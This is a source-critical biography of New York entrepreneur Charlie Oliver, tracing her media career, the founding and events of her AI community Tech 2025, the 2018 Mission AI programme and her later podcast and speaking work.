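# Charlie Oliver, media entrepreneur and founder of Tech 2025

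## Career in advertising, film, law and web video before Tech 2025

Charlie Oliver is a New York entrepreneur who came to artificial intelligence from the media business. She founded Served Fresh Media, a company that advises on digital media strategy, product development, branding and live events. She also founded Tech 2025, a community that runs public events on AI, blockchain, virtual reality and other emerging technologies. She is not an AI researcher, and her published profiles list no technical training.

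Oliver takes part in discussions of AI as an organiser who brings researchers together with people in other lines of work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, invited her onto its podcast in June 2018 for that reason. Introducing the episode, *Mission AI* (2018), the host Ariel Conn said that FLI wanted more voices in the conversation about AI, "and not just AI researchers". Oliver talked about audiences, speakers and events, but did not mention advertising, television or law.

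The main source for those earlier years is Worth's *Charlie Oliver*, an undated magazine profile that reads like the biography a company sends out to conferences. It uses Oliver's first name throughout, keeps the trademark sign after "Served Fresh Media" and closes with a statement of her philosophy. MarketMuse's *Marketing AI Profile*, which a software vendor published on its blog in about 2019, has much of the same text, including the phrase "trenches of old media" and the trademark sign. Both pages probably go back to one text, which Oliver or her company probably wrote, so they count as a single source. Nothing in the account is implausible, and most professional biographies come about this way, but it is Oliver's own version of her career.

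### Advertising, television and film

Worth's account of Oliver's career begins with advertising in New York, at BBDO Worldwide and Condé Nast. BBDO is an agency that makes campaigns for clients, while Condé Nast publishes magazines and sells advertising space in them. Oliver may therefore have experience of both making ads and selling space for them, but Worth gives no year, department or job title for either employer.

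Worth says Oliver next worked on producing sitcoms and dramas at Sony Pictures Entertainment, Paramount Pictures, Warner Brothers and DreamWorks, and then at independent companies that it describes as Oscar winners but doesn't name. It gives no job titles, which matters more here because "producing" is ambiguous. In American television, a producer can be the writer who runs the show, the person who raises the money or the one who keeps the shoot on schedule, and people also use the word loosely for any job on a production staff. Worth doesn't name any programmes either, so readers can't look up the credits.

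Oliver's next listed job was in event management at the Sundance Film Festival, the best-known American showcase for independent film. Such work usually involves managing venues, guests, schedules and crowds, not choosing films. This is the first live-event work in the account, and only Worth mentions it; MarketMuse goes straight from the studios to Served Fresh Media. Oliver may have worked at the festival for one winter or several.

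### Document review

Oliver then spent "several years in corporate law in document review", in Worth's words, at firms including White & Case, Clifford Chance and Wachtell Lipton. This description does not establish whether Oliver worked as a lawyer.

Document review means sorting large quantities of paper and email for a legal matter, such as a lawsuit between companies or a regulator's investigation. Law firms use it to find out what is in their clients' files. Reviewers go through the documents and mark whether each one is relevant to the case, confidential or privileged. The law protects privileged documents, typically because they passed between a client and a lawyer who was giving advice. In a lawsuit, each side generally gives the other its relevant documents but withholds the privileged ones, and more senior lawyers use the reviewers' findings to build the case.

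Firms often hire temporary staff for this, project by project. Many of these reviewers are qualified attorneys, but paralegals and other staff also do the work. The job therefore doesn't establish whether Oliver ever qualified as an attorney, and Worth mentions neither a law degree nor admission to the bar. It also doesn't establish who employed her. Temporary reviewers commonly work through an agency and move from firm to firm. Oliver may have done the same, since Worth lists three large firms and adds "to name a few", but this is a guess, and she may have worked for each firm directly.

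### The webathon and ArtofTalk.tv

From there, according to Worth, Oliver "segued seamlessly" into technology and new media as a producer of web video. The change seems less smooth than that, since reading documents for a law firm is not obvious preparation for making shows. Oliver's earlier television work seems more likely to have led to it, but Worth gives no reason for the change.

Worth's account describes only one project in any detail, an eight-hour live "webathon" for the 2008 presidential election that Oliver co-created and co-produced. It is also the first event in the account with a year attached. Worth does not name her collaborators, the site that carried the programme or the size of its audience, and the programme may not have aired on election night.

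It was a good year to try this. The Nation's *YouTubing the Election* found that citizens and independent groups had made the most-viewed YouTube videos about the two nominees from May onwards. Barack Obama's campaign had produced one of the top twenty about him. Live coverage was opening up as well. Streaming Media's *GOTV* contrasted the broadcasters' massive sets and multiple camera operators on election night with the "armies of one" at blogs and social media sites. YouTube invited voters to post videos from the polls and pinned each to a map of the United States, which had more than 1,200 pins by the next morning. Fox streamed its newsroom unfiltered, and CNN and MSNBC streamed the speeches.

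That background makes an eight-hour live show from independent producers believable, though ambitious. Most citizen video in 2008 was short clips that people could record and upload when they liked. An eight-hour live programme needs a running order, people willing to talk and a way to keep viewers through the dull stretches. Streaming Media does not mention Oliver's webathon, but this proves little because its article dealt mainly with broadcasters and large web companies.

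Oliver formed ArtofTalk.tv "soon thereafter", according to Worth, which probably means around 2009. The site turned television, web and radio talk shows into short video clips of debates and interviews for people to watch on social media. A talk show may run for an hour, but someone scrolling through a social network may give it only two minutes, so an editor has to find an exchange that makes sense by itself. Worth does not give the site's launch or closing date, or say whether or how it made money.

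### Served Fresh Media

Oliver's next venture was Served Fresh Media, which she was still running when FLI interviewed her. Worth and MarketMuse describe its services in nearly the same words: digital strategy, advice to senior management, team building and training, strategic partnerships and product development. Worth adds marketing on digital platforms and for live events. Neither page gives the company's size, but the wide range of services suggests a consultancy that took on what each client needed.

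Worth also reports that the company spotted "trends, breakout companies and market opportunities for brands, investors and press". This part of the business was the closest to Tech 2025, because clients were paying, at least in part, for someone to follow new technology and explain which of it mattered.

Both profiles name the same five clients:

- IBM, the computer company
- the New York Press Club, an association of journalists
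- Digital Media Wire
- Digital Flash
- It's About Time

Digital Media Wire is probably the company now called DMW. DMW's *What We Do* describes a company that sells events, newsletters and marketing to the entertainment and media industry and has produced more than 150 events over fifteen years, including conferences, award shows and startup competitions. If this is the right company, Oliver was working with professional organizers of industry events. The profiles name Digital Flash and It's About Time but don't describe them.

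MarketMuse describes the names on the list as clients that Served Fresh Media has worked with, while Worth describes them as brands that "she has worked with", which could include jobs from before Served Fresh Media existed. Neither describes any of the work, so the IBM entry might refer to a long consulting contract or to one evening's event.

The founding date is also missing. Worth places the company after ArtofTalk.tv, and therefore after the 2008 election, but before the fall of 2016, when it says Oliver launched Tech 2025. That is a window of almost eight years. The profile gives no other dates. It lists the advertising, studio, festival and law-firm jobs in order, but doesn't show how long Oliver spent in any of them or whether some overlapped.

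### What carried over to Tech 2025

Oliver does not trace Tech 2025 to these jobs in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) interview, so most of the connections are inference. The link with Served Fresh Media is the firmest because her own words help support it. *Charlie Oliver*, a short written profile from FLI, lists her as "Founder/CEO TECH 2025 (Served Fresh Media)", as if the two were one business. Asked what she liked about her work, she said it was helping people see the potential of emerging technology, "whether they be clients, members of our community, or our employees". By that description, the consultancy and the public events were the same work for different audiences.

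Tech 2025's debate format plausibly grew out of ArtofTalk.tv. A GarysGuide event listing for the launch of its AI series said every evening would begin with the question "What is AI?" because a scientist, a technologist, an executive and an ethicist would each answer it differently. A talk-show producer books guests on much the same principle. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Oliver recalled telling the experts who came to speak, "The star of the show is the audience." Her habit of thinking about the audience first could have come from television, the webathon or advertising. She probably learned something about running a live event at Sundance, but her years of document review have no visible counterpart in Tech 2025.

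## The founding of Tech 2025 and its first events, 2016 to 2017

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Oliver said that Tech 2025 launched in January 2017 and held its first event on January 11. Worth dates the launch to the fall of 2016. A business directory's entry, *tech 2025*, also gives 2017, but the text looks like the organisation's own description, so it adds little evidence.

Both dates could be right. The first event took place at New York University less than two weeks into January 2017 and had to be planned beforehand, so Oliver was probably working on Tech 2025 by late 2016, and she may have announced it that autumn. January 2017 is the safer date for the start of its public activities, because Oliver tied it to a specific day and event.

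The name Tech 2025 comes from Oliver's forecast that AI would peak within ten years, or around 2025. She explained the name at one of the 2017 events, which the New York news site The Ink covered in *Debating the Potential Dangers of Artificial Intelligence*. She told the audience that the question that always came up about a new technology was when it would be ready and when it would "hit the mainstream".

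Accounts of whom Tech 2025 was for also differ. Worth describes events, workshops and a community for small businesses and entrepreneurs. In 2018 Oliver spoke of engaging with the general public, and Tech 2025's page on Meetup, a site for finding local groups, uses the same phrase. The directory entry mentions professionals and organisations, and advertises help for companies retraining their staff.

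These three descriptions are undated, so they don't establish that Oliver changed her plans. She may have described the business differently to different readers. Her "general public" also included entrepreneurs and software developers. Still, Tech 2025 seems to have invited both people looking for a business opportunity in AI and people frightened by it, and the two groups would probably react differently to an evening on the subject.

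### The think tank format and the chatbot event

Tech 2025 used the term "think tank" for an evening event where an expert spoke and the audience then worked on a problem in small groups.

GarysGuide's *Winner Takes All* gives the schedule for one such evening, a workshop with Julian Togelius of New York University on how researchers use games to train AI. Sign-in and snacks began at six o'clock, followed by five minutes of announcements and a 25-minute talk by Togelius. Groups then had about 70 minutes for exercises, and the last ten minutes were for final thoughts and questions. The schedule gave the audience nearly three times as long as Togelius, whereas a public lecture usually leaves the audience a few minutes at the end.

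The first event was about chatbots, which are programs that hold conversations, often with a company's customers. Oliver said it sold out in two days. She recalled opening by asking who in the room was involved in building chatbots, and said about 20 to 25 percent of the audience raised their hands. When she asked the others what they knew about the subject, most said they knew nothing and had come because the event looked interesting.

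The groups then had to invent a Valentine's Day chatbot and write its "conversational flow". Many commercial chatbots at the time followed a script. A designer wrote the opening line, guessed how a customer might answer and wrote a reply for each guess. A customer who gave an answer the designer had not foreseen would get stuck. Writing such a script on paper takes no programming and depends heavily on knowing how different people talk, so the beginners could contribute.

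Two men of about 25 in the audience ran a startup that worked with agencies making chatbots for brands. They sat in a group with a 75-year-old called John. Oliver said that one of them emailed her about a week later. Talking to John about what the Valentine's conversation should be had convinced them that they had been building chatbots incorrectly. Their scripts were too narrow for the product to appeal to someone like him, and they redid much of their work.

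This is the only example Oliver gave of a Tech 2025 event changing someone's product. She was recalling an email from almost a year and a half earlier, and she did not name the startup or say whether the new chatbots worked any better for older customers. The story is easy to believe, though, because any designer who tried a script on one older user would probably learn the same thing, and these two had apparently never done so.

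### The Asilomar session

Later in 2017 Oliver gave a Tech 2025 audience a harder document to work on, the Asilomar AI Principles. These are 23 guidelines for developing AI safely and for the common good. More than 100 AI researchers and experts in fields such as law, economics and philosophy had agreed on them that January, at a conference FLI hosted at Asilomar in California. Oliver told FLI she was alarmed that the press had announced the principles but had hardly discussed them critically, so she decided to hold that discussion at Tech 2025.

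Her speaker was Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies threats to human civilisation such as nuclear war and runaway AI. Baum went through the 23 principles and gave his opinion of them. Oliver then asked the audience which one thing in the document was so problematic that it should be removed, and what should replace it.

Baum spoke at Tech 2025 twice that year. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) lists a talk called "How to (and how not to) avoid AI apocalypse" in New York on 11 July and again in Brooklyn on 16 November. GCRI's *July Newsletter* mentions the first as a workshop on future AI risk. GarysGuide (2017) advertised the second for Wednesday 15 November, at $20 a ticket, but The Ink's reporter attended on a Thursday, which supports Baum's date.

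The November evening is almost certainly the one Oliver described. GarysGuide announced it as a discussion of the Asilomar principles, and The Ink reported that small groups discussed which principles were most problematic and how to improve them. But Oliver may have tried a similar exercise in July, and some of what she remembered may come from that session.

She remembered the evening as contentious and emotional. The audience was "not happy" with the document, she said, and everyone was concerned about anybody dictating the ethics of AI. They wanted to know whose morals would count and who would police them. Tech 2025 sometimes gave a prize for the best answer or asked the speaker to choose one. Oliver said that Baum chose an idea that night that he had never considered, although he worked on such questions for a living.

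The Ink described a smaller, calmer event with around ten people. Several found the principles too vague and thought they ignored differences between value systems, which is close to the objection Oliver reported. But several also complained that the document had no "kill switch", meaning a way to stop developments that were moving too fast, and some thought researchers had a duty to watch for racist or discriminatory AI. These people wanted firmer rules, which somebody would have to write and enforce. Others worried that too much control would slow progress. Oliver therefore seems to have summarized a divided discussion as a single complaint.

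The event also encouraged criticism. Its announcement on GarysGuide described the Asilomar conference as "exclusive" and included questions about whether anyone could enforce its guidelines and who "these 100 AI experts guiding our future" were. The exercise then required every group to find something wrong. Participants who had read the announcement were therefore likely to object to experts setting the rules, whatever they had thought beforehand.

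Ariel Conn, whose institute had hosted the conference, thought the criticism was a little unfortunate. She said the document was meant partly to acknowledge that one group of people can't decide what morals should be. It sounded to her as though the audience had misinterpreted the document.

The experts at Asilomar may have wanted a wider discussion, as Conn says, but a reader can still object that they wrote the first draft without one. Conn's complaint would be stronger if the audience had thought the principles were binding, but neither Oliver nor The Ink reported that. Oliver had told The Ink that she would pass the audience's feedback on to FLI. Conn responded in June 2018 as if she were hearing it for the first time, though someone else at the institute may have received it.

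### The opioid event

The angriest audience Oliver describes was at an event she held a few weeks later, in December 2017. She wanted people in New York to contribute ideas to a competition Ohio was running for technologies that might help against opioid addiction. She invited emergency responders, doctors and people from drug treatment facilities, so many in the audience worked with addiction or had some personal connection to it.

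One of the speakers was a computer scientist who, Oliver said, had co-created the question-answering system of IBM's Watson, the computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The published transcript gives his name as "James Phan", probably a mishearing of James Fan, who worked on the Watson team. He had already spoken at Tech 2025 and had told Oliver that its audiences were thinking further ahead than researchers assumed.

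He talked enthusiastically about how algorithms could help people understand addiction and make decisions, or even make decisions for them. The audience grew angrier as he spoke, and people stood up and shouted that algorithms could not make decisions for them because addiction was emotional. He did not notice and kept talking, apparently expecting his excitement to catch on. Oliver had to pull him off the stage.

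A GarysGuide listing for 7 December 2017 matches this event in month, city and subject. It advertised a free evening at the Infinito Gallery on the Ohio Opioid Technology Challenge, a competition from the Ohio Third Frontier Commission, a state body. The programme began with data, case studies and personal stories about the epidemic, followed by an introduction to AI and other technologies that might help. The guest speaker was Sam Frons, a recovering addict who had founded Addicaid, an app for people in recovery. Neither Tech 2025 nor the Watson researcher appears in the listing, but Oliver said several people spoke, and two New York events on the same Ohio competition in one month seem unlikely.

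If this was the event, the Watson researcher had a difficult job. Frons could talk about AI as a tool a recovering addict had built for other addicts, while the researcher was an outsider to the subject. Some of his listeners made decisions about patients every day, and they may have heard that a machine would soon take over the part of their work they thought most needed a person.

Oliver called the episode a "perfect example" of how conversations between researchers and the public keep surprising both sides. She thought these conversations were necessary even when they were uncomfortable, and that they would lead to technologies that people "will embrace, and not protest". She assumed that the protest was a problem to solve, but it may also have been good advice. People who treat addiction had told a computer scientist which decisions they did not want to hand over, which anyone designing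 a product for them would need to know.

### Who came, and how Oliver recruited them

Oliver said that by June 2018 Tech 2025 had held more than 40 events in New York and Toronto and had several thousand people in its community. That is more than two events a month for a year and a half, which is a lot for an organisation with one to ten employees, the size given in the directory entry.

Oliver did not explain how she counted the community's several thousand members. Event organisers often include everyone on a mailing list or in an online group. The Brooklyn event drew only about ten people.

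She said engineers, software developers and people in technology companies made up 30 to 35 percent of the audience. That figure may overstate the audience's technical knowledge, because software companies also employ accountants and salespeople. She said the rest included business people, entrepreneurs, students and baby boomers, but gave no figures for age, race or income.

Oliver said she had worked for this mixture from the start. She went to technology events in several cities and found most of them full of white men, especially those about blockchain or cryptocurrency. She did not want Tech 2025 to attract only what she called "the hoodie crowd", meaning white men in their twenties. She was concerned partly for the speakers, arguing that a white man who only ever addresses other white men will believe more strongly in the importance of his own voice.

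When asked how she got such a varied audience, Oliver said that it began with the content. In her early announcements, she told readers that it did not matter who they were or whether they knew any technology, and she specifically mentioned curious baby boomers. The Asilomar announcement similarly described the evening as a non-technical workshop and welcomed marketers, developers, investors, students, "policy wonks" and "aliens from Mars". For the opioid event, Oliver also invited people whose work touched on the problem.

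This seems to have worked best for age. A woman in her sixties told Oliver that she no longer felt like the odd one out. The three participants whom The Ink quoted in Brooklyn were 23, 36 and 55, but one was a software engineer, another ran an education startup, and the third, a radiologist, was about to start work with an AI company. Three people are too few to represent the whole audience, but the announcement had also listed mostly office jobs in technology, marketing and finance. An open invitation on a website for technology events will mainly reach people who already read that website, so Oliver had to ask paramedics directly to bring them in.

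### Does discussion reduce fear of AI?

Oliver told FLI that people arrived at her events curious but very afraid, sometimes so afraid that it surprised her. She thought they were afraid because they did not talk about AI enough "in a substantive way". They read about it online or mentioned it in passing, and the media told them to worry. At Tech 2025 they had to look at each other and solve problems together. She said that by the end of the evening many found that AI "wasn't as bad as they thought it was", and some became excited about it.

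She also said that these people later emailed to ask where they could learn more, and that a few took courses in algorithms. In FLI's written profile of her, Oliver named this as her reason for hope, recalling people who came up to her at events and asked how they could do more.

The opioid evening appears to contradict her, since the audience became more hostile as an expert explained AI at length. Oliver could fairly reply that her claim concerns what happens once people start talking and doing the exercises, not what happens during a lecture. She did not say how the evening ended or whether the audience calmed down after the speaker left the stage. Their anger was also different from fear. They objected to one particular use of AI in a field they knew well, and did not seem to think AI itself was a mysterious menace.

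A bigger problem with the evidence is that Oliver heard mainly from people who had enjoyed themselves. People who go home inspired may well write to the organiser, while those who go home bored, or just as frightened as before, usually say nothing. The audience was also unusual, because its members had given up an evening, and sometimes $20, to talk about technology with strangers. Oliver said that people who take the time to come and listen to each other are showing that they are hopeful about the future. If so, many of them were already hopeful when they arrived, and the event doesn't fully explain how they felt when they left.

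Opinions about technology were also changing outside the events. Oliver said that her community thought differently about technology in mid-2018 than it had in January 2017, and that the speed of the change astonished her and her staff. Tech 2025, the news or a new phone might have made a regular attendee less afraid over that time.

Tech 2025 could have surveyed everyone with the same few questions on arrival, at the end of the evening, and a month later, but Oliver did not mention any such survey in the interview. Without one, her stories are good evidence that some people left less afraid and that a few went on to study the subject. They can't show how common this was, or whether the same evening made other people more afraid.

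Less fear may also not always be the right result. Baum told The Ink that AI might one day become smarter than humans and take over the planet, and that AI in weapons or power systems might fail through bad design or hacking. He said estimates of when this could happen ranged from the early 2020s to never. Someone who had never thought about these risks might have learned a good deal from his talk and reasonably left more worried.

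## Mission AI and Oliver's work since 2018

Oliver started Mission AI because of arguments like the ones at her Asilomar and opioid events. She told the Future of Life Institute that there was a "big, huge gap" in how the general public, researchers and large companies understood AI. She thought the public knew almost nothing about current research. Each group had its own hopes and fears, and she said she had seen these clash at all of Tech 2025's events.

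Tech 2025 (2018) announced the programme in a press release on 21 June, a week before FLI published the interview. The company cited a McKinsey estimate that large technology companies had spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016. It complained that organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and AI Now had not made public education a substantial part of their work. That complaint did not apply to everyone in the field, since FLI had set up an online survey about what people wanted from the future, but Ariel Conn agreed that a huge communications gap remained.

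### The three aims

Oliver's first aim was to explain AI research to the public, including who was doing it and how outsiders could take part. She thought academic papers intimidated many people, so Mission AI would focus on applied research, which is meant to solve practical problems.

She also wanted to produce original research on what people thought about AI, how they wanted others to use it, and what they made of the studies that researchers presented to them. She wanted to bring researchers and the public together and share the findings with companies.

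The opinion research was probably the hardest part, and Oliver called it "a huge thing to take on". She believed that everyone, including her, was wrong about what the public thought, because opinions were changing as quickly as the technology. If so, a single survey would soon be out of date, and Mission AI would have to keep repeating it. It would also have to find people who never go to technology events. Oliver did not describe a questionnaire, a sample or a schedule.

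One of the six aims listed in the press release was to publish AI research "funded by the general public" and present it to researchers and companies, but none was opinion research. Tech 2025 did not say how it would raise the money or who would do the work. Oliver may have meant a single project in which members paid for studies of public opinion. Still, the two descriptions, only a week apart, suggest that she had not settled the plan when she announced it.

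Mission AI began with three named advisers. Andrew Maynard ran the Risk Innovation Lab at Arizona State University, and Deborah Bryant worked on open source software and standards at Red Hat. The third was Randi Williams, a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab who had spoken at Tech 2025 that January.

### Randi Williams and the smart-toy event

Oliver thought that people discussing AI paid too little attention to children, who would be developing the technology themselves in 10 to 15 years. She searched online for research on the subject, found Williams's work and was "blown away".

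Oliver had other reasons for inviting Williams, who was at the start of her career. Oliver wanted to see how the public would receive a researcher without 20 years of experience. Williams is also a black woman, and Oliver wanted to deal "aggressively" with the lack of diversity among the people who do AI research and talk about it.

The event took place on 11 January 2018, exactly a year after Tech 2025's chatbot evening. Its listing, *How are AI Devices and Intelligent Toys Changing the Way Children Think*, gives the venue as the Infinity Gallery in New York. This may well be the "Infinito Gallery" in the December opioid listing, which makes it more likely that the December listing was for Oliver's event.

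Toy companies were having trouble with talking devices at the time. Mattel had recently dropped Aristotle, a voice assistant for children, after complaints about privacy. Tech 2025 instead wanted to discuss how such assistants might change the way children saw themselves and their relationships.

Williams presented a small study she had published with Stefania Druga and others in 2017. The researchers let 26 children aged three to ten (27 aged four to ten, according to the MIT Media Lab) play with Amazon's Alexa, Google Home, a toy robot called Cozmo and a chatbot called Julie. They then asked the children whether they trusted the devices and how clever the devices seemed. Some of the older children thought Alexa was smarter than they were because it could answer all their questions. Younger ones disagreed because it didn't know their favourite song.

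The audience then had to work out how to design safe AI bots for children, and how parents, teachers and toy makers could prepare and protect children. As she had for the opioid event, Oliver had invited people with a stake in the answer, contacting toy companies, toy shops, child psychologists, teachers and children's museums around New York. Neither she nor Williams told FLI what the groups came up with.

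Williams said she mainly learned what people already knew about AI and what they misunderstood. Someone might hear that a system had taught itself chess and conclude that it would next teach itself to hack the government. She had to explain that it could only play chess, and that every new problem took years of work, which was broadly true in 2018. The evening also let her test which metaphors made sense to people outside the field.

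Williams also came away with a new research question: what would children make of one Alexa with several personalities? Someone from a company developing an Alexa "skill", a voice-controlled app, had asked whether children would find it strange if one of the company's characters spoke through the device. Williams had found that children thought of each Alexa as a separate person who happened to share a name with the others. She said the question would never have come up in her own work because she did not write skills with different characters.

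This is a better example of what Oliver wanted from Mission AI than the story about the chatbot startup. The company had a practical problem and Williams knew something about how children might react, but neither had the full answer. Her account is also easier to trust because she was describing her own experience.

Oliver said the audience received Williams very well, and that people came up to high-five Oliver and ask where she had found her speaker. By June Oliver was "adamant" about bringing in more young researchers, who she thought were eager to share their ideas, and Tech 2025 made this one of Mission AI's official aims. One successful evening is little evidence for a policy, especially as talking toys are an easier subject than most AI research, but another such event was a small commitment.

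In the press release, Tech 2025 said research assistants could not engage with the public in this way at their institutions. Williams, however, said her colleagues already wrote blog posts, made videos and recruited members of the public for studies, but the people she studied around MIT were a "select group". She wanted to reach people outside that group and could not afford the thousand-person studies that large companies run.

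Conn introduced Williams as a member of Mission AI's board, but Tech 2025 called her an adviser, so it was probably an advisory board. Nobody explained how she joined, though the January event seems the obvious reason. Williams expected to help with recruitment. She knew young researchers at universities across the country, and many of the people she talked to in AI were women or people of colour.

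Williams has continued to work on children and AI and may have become more worried about it. In 2018 she thought parents were too quick to fear that children would become emotionally dependent on Alexa, because even four-year-olds behaved differently with a device than with a person. According to the summary of her later TEDx talk, *How to raise kids who question AI*, children are forming strong emotional bonds with machines as companies put AI inside toys.

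### The plan for three states and "Ask the Experts"

Oliver spent several months deciding where Mission AI should begin. She settled on Arizona, Indiana and northeast Ohio after reading reports on how automation would affect jobs there. She said the reports had come out the month before. She had the impression that people in all three places felt they were getting too little help from the federal government. Tech 2025 would hold events there, discuss the local findings and collect its own research for residents, researchers and legislators.

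She chose jobs as the subject because it was the greatest concern she heard from the public and executives and in the press. She expected AI to destroy some jobs and create others, and thought people were mostly worried about what would happen in between. But unemployment was very low in 2018, and executives were asking how to fill the jobs they had and train people for new ones. Oliver wanted the events to give people practical advice about what they could do next.

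Oliver's choice of places is a little odd, because she said she had asked herself where the need was greatest but picked places where somebody was already studying the problem. A state that had never looked into automation might have needed her more. But the reports would give a local audience something specific to argue about. Tech 2025 also had useful contacts, since Maynard worked in Arizona and the company had already worked with Ohio on the opioid challenge. Oliver did not mention either as a reason.

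She said the plan had always been for Tech 2025 to leave New York and go where people needed the conversation. Other communities did not get the kind of events held in New York and San Francisco, and she did not think she could simply copy her New York format for them. She expected the first visits to be "a learning process".

"Ask the Experts" was the online part of Mission AI. Tech 2025 would ask researchers to answer questions about an AI story that was getting a lot of attention. They would then present studies that supported or contradicted the story.

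Oliver told FLI about an upcoming session called "Reverse Engineering YouTube's Algorithms." YouTube uses algorithms to decide which videos to recommend, so creators can lose much of their audience and income when the algorithms change. Many creators thought the system was unfair to them. Oliver saw their complaints as a good way to introduce the subject to people who would never come to a lecture on machine learning.

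### What happened to the plans

Tech 2025 promised a summer of live and online events beginning in June 2018. MarketMuse's profile of Oliver, from about 2019, lists one recent event with the programme's name, a "Mission AI Workshop", but doesn't give its date, place, speaker or subject.

The notes to a June 2021 episode of *Fast Forward*, Oliver's Tech 2025 podcast, may indicate what it was. They describe the guest as an AI ethicist who had taught a workshop at Tech 2025 two years earlier. That would fit the date of the MarketMuse profile, but Tech 2025 ran many workshops and this may have been a different one.

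No record has surfaced of Mission AI events in Arizona, Indiana or northeast Ohio, or of the YouTube session taking place. Some of these events may have happened, because small events often leave little trace online. No record of the opinion research has surfaced either, and this matters more, because a survey is only useful to researchers and legislators if they can read it, and Oliver would have had every reason to mention it afterwards. The biography of her that accompanies *The Future of Tech with Charlie Oliver*, a podcast interview from April 2021, does not mention Mission AI.

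The programme may have been too big. Oliver had called the job "herculean", and she was proposing to run events in three distant places, produce an online series and do original research with a very small staff. In December 2018 she released a podcast episode called "Back in the Saddle", with news of a new membership model and spring events. The title suggests that Tech 2025 had taken a break, perhaps soon after the summer when Mission AI was supposed to launch.

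### Oliver's hopes and concerns in 2018

At the end of the FLI interview, Conn asked both guests what worried and excited them most about AI. Oliver worried about who would control the technology and whether its algorithms would be biased. Her greatest fear was that a few companies would control "all the algorithms of the world", and she thought there would be "no coming back from that".

She connected this to personal data. She said people were beginning to realise what companies did with their information and needed to become much more careful with it. She also wanted to help consumers question companies about what they were doing.

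This would help only up to a point. Consumers can pressure a company if they have somewhere else to go, and they would lose that option if a few companies controlled everything. Tech 2025 went further in its press release than Oliver did in her answer, calling new legislation "desperately needed". Oliver had said earlier in the interview that she wanted the public to contribute to discussions about new legislation, but she did not propose any particular law.

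Williams feared that many people would have to wait 30 years for access to the benefits of AI while businesses used it to get further ahead. Oliver said her own concerns were "pretty much the same", and they overlap in that both women feared AI would make powerful people more powerful.

Oliver drew hope from the people who attended her events. She was also excited that technology was prompting everyone to "redefine our reality", though she admitted that not everyone would understand this.

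### Speaking engagements in 2019

By early 2019 Oliver was speaking about AI to the advertising industry, where her career had begun. On 5 February she and Tim Leake hosted CreateTech, a conference in Lower Manhattan run by the 4A's, the trade association for American advertising agencies. MarketMuse lists it among her recent events, and an attendee's blog post, *4A’s 2019 CreateTech Conference* (2019), confirms it. Oliver and Leake told everyone to change seats. Nobody was keen to move, though most people did, and the blogger took the reluctance as a demonstration of how much people dislike change.

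Oliver also spoke during a panel on AI. *Harness the Power of Emerging Tech Like a Techno-Wizard*, by MediaMonks, a production company that took part in the conference, reported her remark that AI was missing "charm". MediaMonks took her to mean that creative people and marketers felt uneasy about a technology whose workings they could not see. She may also have meant simply that AI products weren't much fun to deal with.

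At about the same time, she told MarketMuse that people had become obsessed with giving AI empathy, when they should also be addressing "human empathy in the workplace". Giving AI empathy presumably meant making it recognise how a person feels and respond suitably. The speaker at the opioid evening would have been a good example of her point.

MarketMuse also lists an upcoming talk by Oliver, "The Agile Approach to Marketing AI", at MAICON, a conference on AI in marketing. The idea was that companies should introduce AI in small steps and learn as they go, because a sudden large project can easily fail. The Marketing AI Institute, which organised the conference, says it drew 300 people to Cleveland from 16 to 18 July 2019.

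Whether Oliver spoke there is less certain. Marketing AI Institute's *60+ Speakers Scheduled to Present at the Marketing Artificial Intelligence Conference (MAICON)* does not list her among the featured speakers, but it lists fewer than 20 of the more than 60 people. MarketMuse lists the same session in its profile of Greg Kihlström, a marketing strategist who had written *The Agile Brand*, so the two may have presented it together. Oliver knew him by 2021, when he was a guest on her podcast and she called him "King of Agile".

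### From live events to a podcast

Oliver's podcast is the best dated record of what she did next. Tech 2025 lists episodes from November 2018 to September 2021, with a gap of almost a year before June 2020, when she relaunched it as *Fast Forward*, a show about innovation after the pandemic.

AI was one of many subjects. Only three of the 30 entries on the list have AI or machine learning in the title: an interview with a machine learning specialist, a webinar on why AI had failed to live up to its hype in the pandemic, and the conversation with the AI ethicist. Others covered government technology, 3D printing, small businesses in Brooklyn and a bus driver's ideas about public transport. Some of these guests probably talked about AI too. Maynard appeared in June 2021 to discuss technology news, including facial recognition, so at least one of Mission AI's advisers had stayed in touch.

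Live events seem to have become less frequent. According to Oliver's biography for *The Future of Tech with Charlie Oliver* (2021), Tech 2025 had held more than 80 events since its launch, up from more than 40 by June 2018. It therefore took nearly three years to hold about as many events as it had in its first year and a half. The pandemic would explain part of the slowdown, and the biography may have been slightly out of date.

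The same biography describes Tech 2025 as a community for "professionals" that also sold professional services, whereas in 2018 Oliver had talked mostly about the general public. Her focus may have changed, but a biography for a business audience would naturally mention the paying customers. The interview also covered voice recognition and the effect of technology on children, so she had not dropped her earlier interests.

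Mercier, a podcaster who calls Oliver a friend, interviewed her about AI and automation on an unknown date. They discussed including everyone affected by a new technology in planning for it, and Mercier said this would reduce resistance to change. Oliver had made much the same argument for Mission AI.

### Her most recent known roles

The most recent dated sources that state Oliver's job at the time are from 2021. The April interview introduced her as chief executive and founder of Tech 2025. She was still hosting its podcast on 23 September, when she recommended 30 films from the Brooklyn SciFi Film Festival.

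Alexis Halkovic interviewed Oliver about her career in a more recent episode of Catching North Stars, *Embracing Emerging Technologies, Rethinking Innovation*. The episode page is undated, but the web address of its cover image contains a time stamp from 25 October 2024, so the interview probably came out around then. Oliver was excited and frustrated by the number of important new technologies that had appeared in recent years. In her summary, Halkovic covers how Oliver started Served Fresh Media and Tech 2025, but doesn't say whether Oliver was still running them.

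Halkovic dates Served Fresh Media to 2006, while the 2021 biography gives 2009. The later year fits better with Worth's order of events. Oliver may have done some work under the name before she started the company, or one of the dates may be a mistake.

Oliver's roles in 2025 and 2026 are unconfirmed. Undated profiles from Worth and FLI describe her as a chief executive, but they could be years old.
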